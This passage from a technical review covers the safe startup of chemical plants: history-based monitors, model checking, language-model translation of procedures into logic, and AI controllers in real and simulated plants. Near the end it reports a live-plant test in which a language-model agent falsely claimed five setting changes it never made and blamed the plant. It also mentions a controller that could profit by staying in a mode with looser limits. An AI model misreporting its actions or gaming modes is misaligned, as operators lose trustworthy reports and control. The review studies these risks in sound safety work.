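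Superior's shutdown needs the same formula with "shutdown before isolation" in place of "standby".

At Geismar and Martinez, the rule concerns the configuration of the valves:

always (heat → (piping undisturbed) since (path confirmed open))

always (heat starts → once in the last 30 minutes (path confirmed open))

"Undisturbed" means the unit has not shut down, nobody has worked on the piping and no valve on the path has moved. The path is the relief path for a reboiler and the flow path for a furnace. The 30 minutes are an example. The October 29 check at Martinez would fail both formulas.

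### Two rules on a filling column

A hypothetical column starts empty. The surplus may not exceed 50 tonnes, and feed may enter for at most 15 minutes without outflow, not counting pauses. The crew feeds the column for 10 minutes, pauses for 20 minutes and then resumes.

| Minutes | Feed (tonnes a minute) | Outflow (tonnes a minute) | Surplus at the end (tonnes) | Feeding time without outflow at the end (minutes) | First failure |
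|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 10 | |
| 10–30 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | |
| 30–40 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 20 | Deadline, just after minute 35 |
| 40–50 | 2 | 0 | 60 | 30 | Surplus, just after minute 45 |
| 50–60 | 2 | 1.5 | 65 | 0 | |

The deadline is missed first, and a controller following the rules would stop the feed then. The later rows show what happens if the feed continues. At minute 40 the surplus still has a margin of 10 tonnes, but the deadline has a margin of −5 minutes. An ordinary clock would have raised the alarm at minute 15, while the feed was paused.

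At minute 50 outflow begins and the stopwatch resets, but the column still gains half a tonne a minute. Only the surplus rule covers this slower overfilling. The monitor should also keep the earlier failure on record. Roşu defines a safety property as one that no later event can restore once it is violated, so outflow at minute 50 does not undo the deadline missed at minute 35.

### How memory turns history into a limit

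A monitor can check this column by storing only two numbers, the surplus and the stopwatch time, rather than every earlier flow. It updates both after each reading, and the rules become ordinary upper limits of 50 tonnes on the surplus and 15 minutes on the stopwatch.

The same method works for other rules about history. Let x be the plant's present readings, q its mode and m the monitor's memory. At step k, the monitor calculates

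m(k) = U(m(k − 1), x(k), q(k)),

where U is a fixed updating rule. The requirement is then that x, q and m together stay inside a fixed region. Engineers call this combination an enlarged state.

*Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) gives rules for updating temporal logic formulas at each reading. "Once A" is true now if A is true now or if "once A" was true at the previous reading. "A since B" is true now if B is true now, or if A is true now and "A since B" was true at the previous reading. A monitor can therefore store the latest value of each part of the formula instead of the whole history. The method uses two bits for each part, one for the present reading and one for the previous. The first formula for the Institute treater has nine parts, so its monitor needs 18 bits however long the plant runs.

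| Requirement | What the monitor stores | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent before feed | A flag: clean sample, no feed since | The flag is on when feed starts |
| Outflow soon after feed | A stopwatch | At most T |
| Limited surplus | A running total | At most M_max |
| Steam barrier | The current mode | At least 2 psi above the regenerator on standby, and above the main column |
| Open path before heat | A flag and the time since confirmation | The flag is on during heating; at most 30 minutes when heating starts |

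Roşu proved that every safety property can be written as "always" followed by a condition on the past, and that the safety properties are exactly those that a monitor with memory can check. The monitor in the proof stores everything that has happened, so the theorem does not guarantee that a small memory is enough. Roşu also showed that some safety properties are arbitrarily hard to monitor. The plant rules here are easy to monitor because a few flags, timers and totals hold all the history needed to check them.

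A static envelope therefore fails because it lacks variables and modes, not because it uses limits. Adding a variable such as a purge timer doesn't change what the plant is allowed to do, because the timer only records what has happened. The restriction comes from the limit then placed on the timer. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) gives rules for adding such history variables so that the enlarged specification is equivalent to the original.

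*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses the same device, a flag that stays at 1 only while the whole path so far has met a constraint. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), on security rules for operating systems, divides a monitor's memory into flags for past events and a separate record for each deadline. Its flags stay on permanently, but a plant's flags have to switch off again because a sample or valve check stops being valid when conditions change.

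The controller needs access to this memory too, because the sensors alone may not be enough to distinguish a finished purge from one that has just begun. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that a learning agent that receives the monitor's state along with the present state can do as well on goals that depend on history as an agent that remembers the full history.

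A monitor's memory also needs the right starting value. At Texas City, a running total that started from zero with the day shift would have missed the liquid the night crew had added. Havelund and Roşu's monitors treat the system as having always been in the state shown by the first reading. They chose this as the best guess for computer programs, but it is a poor one for a firebox. Under Yamaguchi and colleagues' definitions, "throughout the last 10 minutes" covers only the part of that period for which readings exist, so a monitor that restarted ten seconds ago with the fan already running would count the purge as complete. After a restart, timers should begin at zero and permission flags should be off. Totals should be treated as unknown until somebody has measured what is in the vessel.

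### Batch control, procedure automation and state-based control

Plants already use much of this without the formulas. Makers of drugs, foods and specialty chemicals often work in batches, and each batch follows a sequence of steps. The main standard for batch control is ISA-88, published by the International Society of Automation. Its international version, *Batch control* (SIST, 2001), separates basic control, which holds equipment in a given condition and includes interlocks, from procedural control, which carries out actions in order. The smallest unit of a procedure is a phase, and the standard includes a table showing how phases move between states. *Understanding S88 States in Control System Modeling* (E Tech Group) lists the usual states, including idle, running, holding, held, restarting, aborting and complete.

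"Mode" means different things in ISA-88 and in hybrid automata. In ISA-88, it refers to how a sequence advances, for example automatically or by hand. An ISA-88 "state" is closer to an operating mode in a hybrid automaton, although it describes the progress of a procedure, not the condition of the whole plant.

ISA-106 covers continuous plants. ISA published it in August 2023, after technical reports in 2013 and 2017 (Robinson, 2023, *ISA-106*). Its scope includes startup, shutdown, abnormal situations, holds and changes of feed or product (ISA, 2023). Engineers can automate a procedure in either of two styles. Sequence-based control translates the written steps directly into commands. State-based control covers the whole cycle from startup through running to shutdown and back.

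Morgan explains the state-based style in *Automating procedures in the continuous process*. The system is always in exactly one state, such as stopped, starting, production, stopping or fault, and enters the next state only when the conditions for it are true. The current state can determine which alarms and automatic shutdowns are active. A control program written this way is close to a hybrid automaton.

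Morgan, a safety engineer at Siemens, describes a plant whose reaction gives off a great deal of heat. During production, the plant needed an automatic shutdown at a high temperature. During startup, it needed a higher temperature setting and a second shutdown triggered by the rate of temperature change. Engineers programmed the safety instrumented system, the separate protective hardware, to switch these functions on and off by phase so that operators would not have to bypass and restore them by hand during startup. The example shows that safety equipment can practically apply different limits in each mode, and even a limit that depends on recent temperature readings. Morgan says such systems make plants safer and reduce operators' workload, but gives no incident figures.

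ISA-106 covers the connection to the safety instrumented system but not the automated procedures inside it. A plant could therefore follow ISA-106 and have its rules about order only in the ordinary control system. If breaking a rule could kill people, as at Institute, the rule also needs to be built into the safety system's separate hardware.

Automation also repeats a procedure's mistakes. A practitioner in Chemical Processing's *Interest Builds In State-Based Control* points out that operators may not follow a written procedure exactly, whereas a state-based program performs exactly the steps programmed into it. That consistency helps only if the steps are right, and they were not in the hydrofluoric acid unit that Bridges and Marshall describe.

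A state-based program contains one acceptable way to start the plant, and its steps follow the rules about order because a programmer arranged them that way. If an AI controller replaces the program and chooses its own steps, those rules are lost unless engineers have written them down separately. To do that, the engineers would have to go through the old program and decide which steps come first for safety and which only for convenience.

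### What the formulas cannot cover

No program can evaluate a formula about something the plant doesn't measure, such as the position of valve B at Martinez. A formula can also pass because the instruments can't detect the condition that should trigger it. Suppose a rule had required the furnace to shut down if diesel flowed backward through the startup line. The meter could not register reverse flow, so the program would never have found the condition true and the rule would have passed all night.

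Logicians call a rule vacuously satisfied when it holds only because its trigger never occurs. Yamaguchi and colleagues' tool can detect this. In their example, a grant must follow every request within five units of time, so a run with no requests satisfies the rule without testing it. Engineers would learn from a report of vacuous satisfaction that the trigger was never recorded, but not whether the plant had behaved well or the sensor had missed the event. Rules that give permission are safer if an unknown condition counts as unmet. For example, heating should require evidence that the path is open, not just a lack of evidence that it is closed.

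Limits that depend on the mode work only if the mode is identified correctly. At Geismar, staff may have wrongly regarded the standby reboiler as out of service and therefore not in need of pressure relief. An AI controller should not be able to decide for itself which mode the plant is in. In Morgan's plant the startup temperature limit was higher than the production limit, so a controller rewarded for output might gain by staying in "startup". The specification should use measurements to determine when the plant enters a mode and set a maximum time in that mode. If the readings fit no mode, the plant should be treated as being in an upset.

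When units are connected, the number of possible mode combinations multiplies. Five units with six modes each have 6⁵, or 7,776, combinations, and engineers will examine only some of them. At Torrance, the reactor was on standby while the main column was still circulating, and the hydrocarbon came from that column.

A formal specification covers only the hazards that the review team identified. At Institute, a formula limiting methomyl would not have covered MSAO, the other reactive ingredient. Roşu shows that no formal language can express every safety property, because there are as many safety properties as real numbers and far fewer formulas. In practice, the larger difficulty is translating what people already know into formulas. Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues, in *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, attribute this difficulty to the many features a signal can have and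 to the differences in what specification languages can express.

Hybrid automata and temporal formulas also treat unforeseen actions differently. A set of formulas allows anything it does not forbid, while a hybrid automaton, which is a graph of modes, allows only the moves between modes that somebody has drawn. At Torrance, a controller confined to such a graph could not have opened the piping while on standby unless somebody had drawn that move. The graph also blocks good improvisations in an emergency, so people need a way to take over. It does not restrict moves within a mode, where the controller may do anything that stays inside the limits.

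### Rules that leave no way out

Rules that are individually sensible can be impossible to follow together. Even a single rule can be impossible to follow if the equipment can't meet it, as was apparently the case with the weak heater at Institute.

Conflicting rules may instead lead a controller to a bad solution. Suppose engineers add a third rule for the invented column, which keeps the outlet shut until the column holds 40 tonnes so that the furnace doesn't run dry. At 2 tonnes a minute this takes 20 minutes, but the deadline for outflow is 15. The controller can satisfy both precautions only by filling the column faster, at about 2.7 tonnes a minute or more. A maximum feed rate of 2 tonnes a minute would rule out that solution but leave no permitted way to start.

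Roşu calls a monitor persistent if every condition it can reach permits at least one next event. Checking for persistence would expose some dead ends, but the only permitted event may be one the controller cannot bring about, such as a good laboratory result.

A dead end can make a dangerous design look safe. The heater's Lighting mode can last at most ten seconds. If its automaton had no transition back to Off, it would have no permitted continuation after ten seconds without a flame. Time would stop in the model, so a verifier would find no explosion beyond that point, even though gas would keep gathering in the real firebox. Henzinger calls an automaton nonzeno if it can never prevent time from going on, and notes that only nonzeno designs are realizable. Combining two nonzeno automata can produce one that lacks this property, so checking each unit's rules separately is not enough.

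Most of these rules also hold in a plant that never starts. Doing nothing satisfies every formula about feed and heat, but it is no solution for a cracker on standby, which needs steam to stay safe. A specification therefore has to require that a safe state always remains within reach. Engineers can define this by working backward:

R₀ = the conditions in which the plant can safely remain

R(k + 1) = R(k), plus every permitted condition from which some permitted action leads into R(k), whatever disturbance occurs

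R(N) then contains the conditions from which the controller can reach safety in at most N steps, and the controller must stay inside it. For the invented column, suppose the feed valve takes two minutes to close. Up to 4 more tonnes can enter in that time, so the controller has to start closing the valve at 46 tonnes, not 50. For a cracker on standby, R(N) would include only conditions in which the steam will last until the crew isolates the reactor from the main column.

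The temporal formulas above cannot express this requirement, because each is evaluated on a single run. Whether the controller can still bring the plant to a safe state depends on the runs it could still choose, and engineers need a plant model to work those out.

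## Translating procedures and checking them against a model of the plant

Model checking looks for rule violations before they happen, whereas a monitor reports them only afterward. A program called a model checker searches every sequence of events that a simplified model of the plant allows, and if one breaks a rule, it returns that sequence as a counterexample. Engineers can use it on a written startup procedure, the software that carries it out, or the restrictions they plan to put on an AI controller.

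### Two valves and a heater

Suppose liquid enters a heater through valve A and leaves through valve B. Each valve is open or closed and the heater is on or off, which makes eight possible states. The rule is

always (heater on → A open and B open).

An interlock lets the heater start only when both valves are open. People can open or close either valve, or switch the heater off, at any time. The model checker begins with both valves closed and the heater off, then finds the states that are one move away, two moves away and so on.

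| Moves from the start | New states | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both valves closed, heater off | Holds |
| 1 | Only A open, or only B open, heater off | Holds |
| 2 | Both valves open, heater off | Holds |
| 3 | Both valves open, heater on | Holds |
| 4 | Only A open, or only B open, heater on | Broken |

One counterexample is to open A, open B, start the heater and close A. The interlock fails because it checks the valves only when the heater starts. If engineers also lock both valves open while the heater is on, the search finds five states and then no new ones. The rule therefore holds in the model for sequences of any length, which no number of trial startups could show.

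The result depends on which moves the model includes. If the lock blocks only commands from the control room, a worker can still close valve A by hand. Adding that move to the model brings the counterexample back, and no controller can prevent it. The engineers then need a physical lock, or a weaker rule that the heater must turn off within a few seconds of either valve closing.

Clarke, Emerson and Sistla showed in *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* that the effort of the search grows only in proportion to the size of the rule and the size of the model. But each extra two-valued variable can double the number of states in the model. Park (1997), in *Formal Verification and Dynamic Validation of Logic-based Control Systems*, calculated that simulating every combination of 100 variables would take about 4 trillion years at ten billion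 simulations a second. Model checkers reduce the problem by handling large sets of states together.

### Early experiments on alarms, burners and a leak test

Computer scientists first used model checking on circuits and communication protocols. In *Automatic verification of sequential control systems using temporal logic* (1992), Moon, Powers and colleagues applied it to two small chemical-plant systems, a burner and an alarm. The alarm's horn had to sound if the level or temperature was too high and nobody had acknowledged the alarm. Once sounding, the horn could stop only when an operator pressed a button, and pressing the button had to silence it. Park later rebuilt the alarm model with two state variables, one for the horn and one for the acknowledgment, and confirmed that it obeyed all three rules.

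Other studies in the 1990s covered a batch reactor, a system for moving solids and a furnace standard. *Verification of a Chemical Process Leak Test Procedure* (Turk, Probst and Powers, 1997) checked a written procedure for finding leaky valves, which can let gas into a furnace that is shut down. The crew traps gas under pressure between closed valves, waits five minutes, then opens small taps one at a time to look for bubbles. If no bubbles appear, the gas has escaped through a downstream valve, and if they never stop, gas is leaking in from upstream. The crew replaces the suspect valve and restarts the test.

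The model checker tested whether the procedure finds leaking valves, does not replace sound ones and eventually ends. The first model had 24 two-valued variables, which allow nearly 17 million combinations. Only 5,944 of these could occur, and the check took five seconds. It showed that a leak in one of the taps could lead the crew to replace a sound valve, so the revised procedure tests the taps first.

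A second model included leaks too slow for an operator to notice. It showed that the procedure could miss slow leaks in three valves. In the revised procedure, the crew checks at every tap that the bubbles both start and stop.

Turk and colleagues kept the search short by simplifying the model. Pressure is either high or atmospheric, and it evens out immediately between connected pipes. Giving every valve its own variable raised the run time from 3 seconds to more than 5 minutes, so they simplified other parts. The model also doesn't represent time, so it can show that the crew checks the valves in a sound order, but not whether a five-minute wait is long enough.

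Park checked control programs for industrial burners against rules they should satisfy. One program came from a Dow Chemical guideline and passed every rule Park tried. Another, from a plant that makes an ingredient of polyurethane, had 97 state variables, 392 inputs and 56 shutdown interlocks. Park took 22 rules from the programmers' comments in its code, and the program failed 13 of them. Either the code or the comments could have been wrong, and Park did not have enough information to tell which.

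Some of the 13 may also have been false alarms. Park's method examines one step at a time, and *Application of Formal Verification and Falsification to Large-Scale Chemical Plant Automation Systems* (Rawlings, Wassick and Ydstie) shows that the method can reject a correct program because of a state the program never enters.

Translating the program into logic exposed six probable coding errors even before the check. One condition required a reading to be both above a value and no higher than it, so it could never be true. Elsewhere, two gas valves had identical logic.

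None of these methods covers a temperature or level that varies continuously. Dimitriadis, Shah and Pantelides (1997), in *Modeling and safety verification of discrete/continuous processing systems*, included such quantities by modeling the plant in fixed time steps. Engineers supply the plant model, the possible disturbances and the conditions that count as unsafe. An optimization program then searches for a combination of disturbances that leads to an unsafe condition. Dimitriadis and colleagues tried this on several simple examples and one industrial-scale case. Such a search could help with accidents that have several simultaneous causes, like the one at Institute, but it can only combine disturbances that the engineers have listed.

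### Modern plant programs

Two decades after these experiments, Rawlings and colleagues checked the control programs of two Dow batch units, a wash tank with 236 discrete variables and a reactor with 752. Their model checker could handle only about 150 variables at a time, so for each test they kept the variables most closely connected to the question and let the others take any value.

The tests require no knowledge of the chemistry. They check whether a variable is permanently stuck, whether two operating modes can be active at once, whether the program can always get back to every mode, and whether deleting a piece of logic would change anything. On the largest models of the wash tank, the tests found 15 stuck variables and 44 pieces of logic that had no effect. None was an error, since programmers sometimes include redundant logic to make a program clearer. These results show that the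 method works on real plant code, but not that it catches dangerous mistakes.

A small invented example in the same paper does contain a mistake. A reactor goes through four modes: reset, heat, react and cool. The program lets the reactor return from cooling to reset only if a "reaction complete" flag is on, but that flag can be on only in the react mode. The reactor therefore gets stuck in cooling after its first batch. The algorithm proves this without a model of the reaction, so it can find some of the dead ends that make a set of rules impossible to follow.

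### Generating a procedure

A model checker can also produce a procedure. If engineers use it to check the claim that the heater between valves A and B never comes on, it returns a counterexample in which A opens, B opens and the heater starts. That sequence is a startup procedure. *Automatic Synthesis for the Reachability of Process Systems* uses counterexamples this way to generate operating sequences for process plants.

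A sequence found like this shows only that a startup can succeed, and it gives no next step if valve B sticks. Supervisor synthesis, which Rawlings and colleagues use in their search for dead ends, computes which actions to forbid in each state so that the rules always hold. For the heater, it would forbid starting the heater with either valve closed and closing either valve while the heater is on. Everything else would remain allowed. This suits an AI controller better than a single procedure because the controller can choose its own route.

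Another option is automatic planning, in which engineers describe each action by its preconditions and effects, and a solver finds a sequence that reaches the goal. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) notes that some solvers handle numerical limits well, but that writing the descriptions is still mostly manual and needs an expert. Writing the rules for a model checker is also mostly manual and needs an expert, so researchers have turned to language models for help.

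### From prose to formulas

A translation can look right and still change the rule. Take the instruction "keep the fuel valve closed until the purge is complete". Temporal logic has an "until" operator, so the obvious formula is

(fuel valve closed) until (purge complete).

This formula doesn't restrict anything after the first purge. If the burner fails to light, the crew can reopen the fuel valve without another purge and still satisfy the formula. The usual definition of "until" also requires the purge to finish eventually, so a crew that sensibly abandons the startup before then breaks the rule. Engineers can find both mistakes by testing the formula on two runs, one with a failed lighting attempt and one abandoned before the purge finishes.

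Recent tools deal with different parts of the translation. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) makes the language model's output follow the grammar of the logic. This prevents malformed formulas but would not rule out the faulty "until" formula, which is grammatical. *GinSign* (2025) matches the words of a sentence to the names of a system's signals. At Martinez, operators disagreed about which valve was the "Taylor Bypass Valve", and no translator could have identified it from the procedure alone.

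*FacProcessTwin* (2026) offers a reasonable answer to this problem. In its system, a language model reads a food factory's written procedures, builds a model of each process and proposes which live machine signal belongs to each part. Where a wrong match would be unsafe, the system asks an operator. The evaluation covered 16 production processes from a single plant, all described in similar wording, so it does not show how well the system would work elsewhere.

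*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) records typical errors that language models make when they write rules for software. A model may add checks that are not in the requirement, or swap two requirements so that each rule tests the wrong one. Some requirements could not be written in the chosen logic.

Even a low error rate matters when a procedure needs many rules. If a translator gets each rule right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 rules of a startup are right is only 13 percent. Somebody still has to review every formula, preferably with examples of runs it allows and runs it forbids.

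Language models can also write the control program itself. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 simulated tasks with equipment such as conveyors, lifts and grippers. GPT-5.5 completed 84 percent of the easy cases but 25 percent of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. In a typical failure, the program has the steps in the right order but doesn't confirm that one has worked before starting the next. It closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift, so if gripping takes longer than usual, the lift rises without the workpiece.

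Kim and colleagues also tried four methods that combine writing programs with checking them, and found no consistent improvement. One program passed all the checks generated for it but could not finish its task. Both the program and the checks required the receiving device to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go, but the device could confirm this only afterward. A more capable model would probably make such mistakes less often. But checking a program against its rules will not reveal a misunderstanding that shaped both, so the rules need to come from a separate source, such as a hazard review.

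### Following every possible temperature

Reachability analysis extends the search to quantities that vary continuously. It starts with all the conditions the plant might begin in and computes a region containing every condition the plant could reach a moment later under any permitted disturbance. It repeats this step until the startup is over. If none of these regions contains an unsafe condition, the model is safe.

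If the computed region overlaps unsafe conditions, the plant may still be safe. Rawlings and colleagues note that the region can be computed exactly only for a severely restricted class of systems. For other systems, programs compute a region that is somewhat too large, and the overlap may lie only in the excess.

Suppose a vessel of liquid starts at 20°C and warms by between 1.8 and 2.2 degrees a minute. After t minutes its temperature is between

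20 + 1.8t and 20 + 2.2t,

so after half an hour it is between 74 and 86°C. If the liquid boils at 100°C, boiling may begin at any time from about 36 to 44 minutes. For those eight minutes, the analysis has to follow two possibilities with different equations, one for liquid that is still warming and one for liquid that is turning to vapor. If five connected vessels all start to boil during overlapping periods, they can do so in 120 different orders.

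During steady operation, the control loops keep returning each reading to its target, which also keeps the computed region small. During startup, readings change by large amounts and operators control many of them by hand, so the region keeps growing.

Simple equations also become less accurate over a wide temperature range. A model of the Geismar reboiler that assumes constant propane density might be good enough in steady running. But it would have predicted that a shell 70 percent full at the start would stay 70 percent full as it heated, so it would not have predicted the rupture.

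Filling and emptying equipment can make a model's equations fail. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulate an acetone plant and calculate the acetone fraction in the reactor by dividing the amount of acetone by the total amount of liquid. That works in a running reactor, but in an empty one it means dividing zero by zero. Their simulation is for faults during normal production, so it doesn't need to handle an empty reactor, but a startup model does. A startup model also has to represent trays and pumps without liquid, and pipes full of nitrogen.

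### When nobody has measured the startup

Park warns that a model-checking proof applies to the model, not the plant. Startups also provide few measurements to build a model from. Marathon's first flow model of the Martinez furnace was wrong even though engineers built it after the accident, when they knew what to look for.

One approach is to assume very little about the plant. Rawlings and colleagues leave chemistry out of their model and allow any sensor reading at any time. If a program never activates two modes at once under that assumption, it never will in the real plant, as long as the hardware runs the program correctly. A proof that the fuel valve stays closed until the purge timer reaches ten minutes holds in the real plant on the same condition, but it cannot show that ten minutes of purging is enough.

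For questions like that, engineers can use deliberately wide ranges, but the analysis may then no longer prove anything useful. If the vessel's heating rate could be anywhere from 1 to 3°C a minute, its temperature after half an hour is between 50 and 110°C, so engineers can't rule out boiling.

Engineers can also compare the model with records of past startups, but these are usually scarce. Even if a model's predicted ranges had contained all 19 recorded startups at Texas City, the chance of the next startup falling outside them could still have been as high as 15 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That calculation also assumes the next startup resembles the earlier ones, which was not true of the one that ended in the explosion.

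Testing a simulator against its own model cannot show how accurately it predicts a real plant. Vyas and Mercangöz compared ways of checking the actions that language models proposed in response to 20 plant faults. One was to simulate each action first, but the simulation used the same model as the simulated plant, so its predictions had no modeling error. The experiment is more informative about checks that do not rely on predictions. With the smallest of the four language models, the plant stopped in 13 of the 20 cases without checks. Fixed checks on evidence, authority and operating limits reduced this to 7, while using a language model as the judge increased it to 15.

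The controller can also compare the plant with the model during operation. If the predicted range for the vessel after half an hour is 74 to 86°C and the thermometer reads 92°C, something is missing from the model. The controller should then stop relying on the proof and move the plant to a condition known to be safe without it. *From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for language models that respond to plant faults, with checks during operation and a fallback if no acceptable plan exists.

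This comparison would have helped little at Institute, because a model given the faulty steam reading would have predicted about the same temperature rise as the reaction produced. Catching the error would have required a measurement independent of the steam meter, such as the position of the steam valve.

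## AI controllers in running plants and in startup experiments

An AI controller has been moving valves in a Japanese chemical plant since 2022, but no company appears to have published a trial of one starting up a plant. The controller learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers have applied the same method to startups, so far in simulation.

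### Two valves at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, purifies butadiene, one of the rubber's ingredients, in a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant. Operators used to adjust two valves on this column about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). They were trying to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain and snow kept disturbing this balance, and conventional automation had not been able to maintain it.

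The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a reinforcement-learning algorithm called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming). Yokogawa (2022) describes an 18-month project to have it control the two valves. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the algorithm on it. They then compared its outputs with live data and with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted.

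From January 17 to February 21, 2022, the controller moved the valves itself for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing in which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years.

The companies report that the controller cut steam use by about 40 percent compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving may be a smaller share of the column's total steam use.

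Engineers put rule-based limits around the controller and kept the plant's existing alarms and interlocks. Operators can switch the controller off and go back to conventional control. They were nervous at first because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. In Yokogawa's case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. Although they were able to stop it, they were evidently unsure whether they were allowed to.

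All these figures come from the two companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, and the accounts don't fully agree. In 2023 Yokogawa reported that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but its case study describes a new, more stable version that went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown. This disagreement matters for restarts because it affects whether a controller should be checked again whenever the plant changes.

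None of the accounts identifies who runs the column during startup and shutdown. The plant's staff describe a controller that keeps the level within 5 percent of its target, which suggests that it works on a column that is already running. Operators probably start the column themselves and switch the AI on afterward. Four years of use "through regular shutdowns" therefore shows that the controller can resume control after a shutdown, but not that it can start the column.

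Fixed limits on the controller's outputs suit this job because the column stays in one operating mode, a person can take over either valve at any time, and neither valve has to move before the other. None of these conditions holds during a startup.

### Switching crude oil at Kawasaki

A second AI system comes closer to running a transition. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) describes a crude oil distillation unit at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery that has run under AI control since January 2024. The system monitors 24 key quantities, uses up to 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves at once.

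Refineries regularly switch crude oils while the unit keeps running, which disturbs flows and temperatures throughout it. The AI steadies the unit during these switches and during changes in throughput. Preferred Networks, which developed the system with ENEOS, reports better stability than under manual control, but its announcement does not give the number of switches or how often a reading crossed a limit. A crude switch is also milder than a startup, because the equipment is already hot and full, with fluid flowing through it.

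Fusion researchers have tested a learned shutdown on a real machine, the TCV tokamak, an experimental fusion device. *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used 311 recorded plasma pulses to learn how to ramp a plasma down, then tried the resulting trajectories on the tokamak.

### Startups and upsets in simulation

Two studies from Imperial College London and Shell trained controllers to start up a simulated reactor that makes a polymer and gives off heat, using only records of earlier runs like those a company might keep. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) also tested changes of product grade. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) added a penalty for actions unlike those in the records.

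Lee and colleagues trained a language model to change the power of a simulated nuclear reactor from 250 megawatts (MW) to targets between 20 and 240 MW. Vyas and Mercangöz gave language-model agents 20 sets of faults in their simulated acetone plant to test whether the agents could keep it running.

| Study | Task | Without the AI, or with a simpler one | With the AI | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
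| Durkin and colleagues, *Safe Deployment* | Reactor startup, scored from 0 (worst recorded run) to 100 (best) | 39 on average | 99 on average | No count of violations |
| Durkin and colleagues, *HOFLON* | Reactor startup | Typical temperature error of about 2°C | About 1°C | No count of violations |
| Lee and colleagues | 4,500 changes of reactor power | Average error of 0.84 MW for a model trained on this task alone | 0.75 MW | Temperatures within limits in every run |
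| Vyas and Mercangöz | 20 fault scenarios | 18 plant stops | 5 to 8 stops with three of the four models | Agents could not bypass the safety functions |

The task behind these impressive-looking startup results leaves out most of what makes a startup dangerous. In *HOFLON* the reactor begins full of liquid and already at its target temperature of 77°C, so nobody has to fill, heat or purge it. The controller chooses only the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction, so there are no steps it could take in the wrong order.

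It also acts only once every half hour. The treater at Institute was warming by more than two degrees a minute shortly before it burst, and at that rate a reactor would gain over 60 degrees between decisions. A separate, faster interlock would have to deal with a runaway.

The AI was also compared with controllers that are easy to beat. To create varied records for *HOFLON*, the researchers multiplied a conventional controller's settings by random factors between 0.3 and 1, which made most of the recorded controllers slower to react than the original. Beating them does not show that the AI would beat a well-tuned controller or an experienced crew.

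Neither study counts violations. The scores reward a controller for approaching its target quickly and staying there, so a controller could have a high average despite a few dangerous runs. Kim and colleagues handle this better in their benchmark for control programs. They score safety violations separately from success and keep a violation on record even if the program later completes its task.

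A controller that learns from operating records can also learn the operators' bad habits. *HOFLON*, by Durkin and colleagues, treats the range of past operation as a safe envelope and penalizes the controller for leaving it. On the Texas City column, that penalty would have discouraged a controller from keeping the level where the procedure required it.

Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, avoid some of this by keeping the engineers' recipe. The AI adjusts only the recipe's numbers and the settings of its simple controllers. It needs less data than a controller that learns from scratch, and engineers can still read the steps. If the recipe adds solvent before feed, the AI can't reverse the order. However, a recipe can't adapt when a step fails in a way nobody planned for.

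The results of Vyas and Mercangöz concern upsets, another kind of transition. Under the study's assumed prices, the 18 stops cost $399,000, and the agents recovered between $209,000 and $265,000 of that. In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, none of the single actions examined in the study would have saved production. These scenarios may account for four of the remaining stops. A safe shutdown is the right outcome in such a case, although the benchmark counts it as a loss.

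### Agents that misreport what they have done

Language models can explain their commands, which should help an operator decide whether to accept them. In Lee and colleagues' reactor task, the explanations predicted the final fuel temperature to within 0.4°C on average. But the closing assessment was copied from the training records and was identical in all 4,500 responses, so an operator could learn nothing from it about a particular command.

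Lee and colleagues also let the model run a small physical generator for 54 minutes. It handled 455 requests in a row, with targets of at most 12 milliwatts. After each change of target, the model's first command missed by a median of 16 percent, and it used new measurements to correct later commands. Correcting a miss afterwards is acceptable on a laboratory bench, but some startup steps can be attempted only once.

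*Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports a test on a live plant, where language-model agents changed temperature and humidity settings through a safety layer that could refuse their commands. The agents reached the target range in 12 of 14 runs. In one temperature run, an agent issued no commands for more than three hours but reported five setting changes, and it claimed to have read back the values for four of them. When it noticed that the setting had not moved, it blamed the plant.

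The safety layer controlled the agents' actions on the plant but not their reports to people. During a startup, a false report that a valve is open could be as dangerous as a wrong command, because someone may act on it. Confirmations therefore have to come from the instruments or a person at the valve, never from the agent's report.

### Shields

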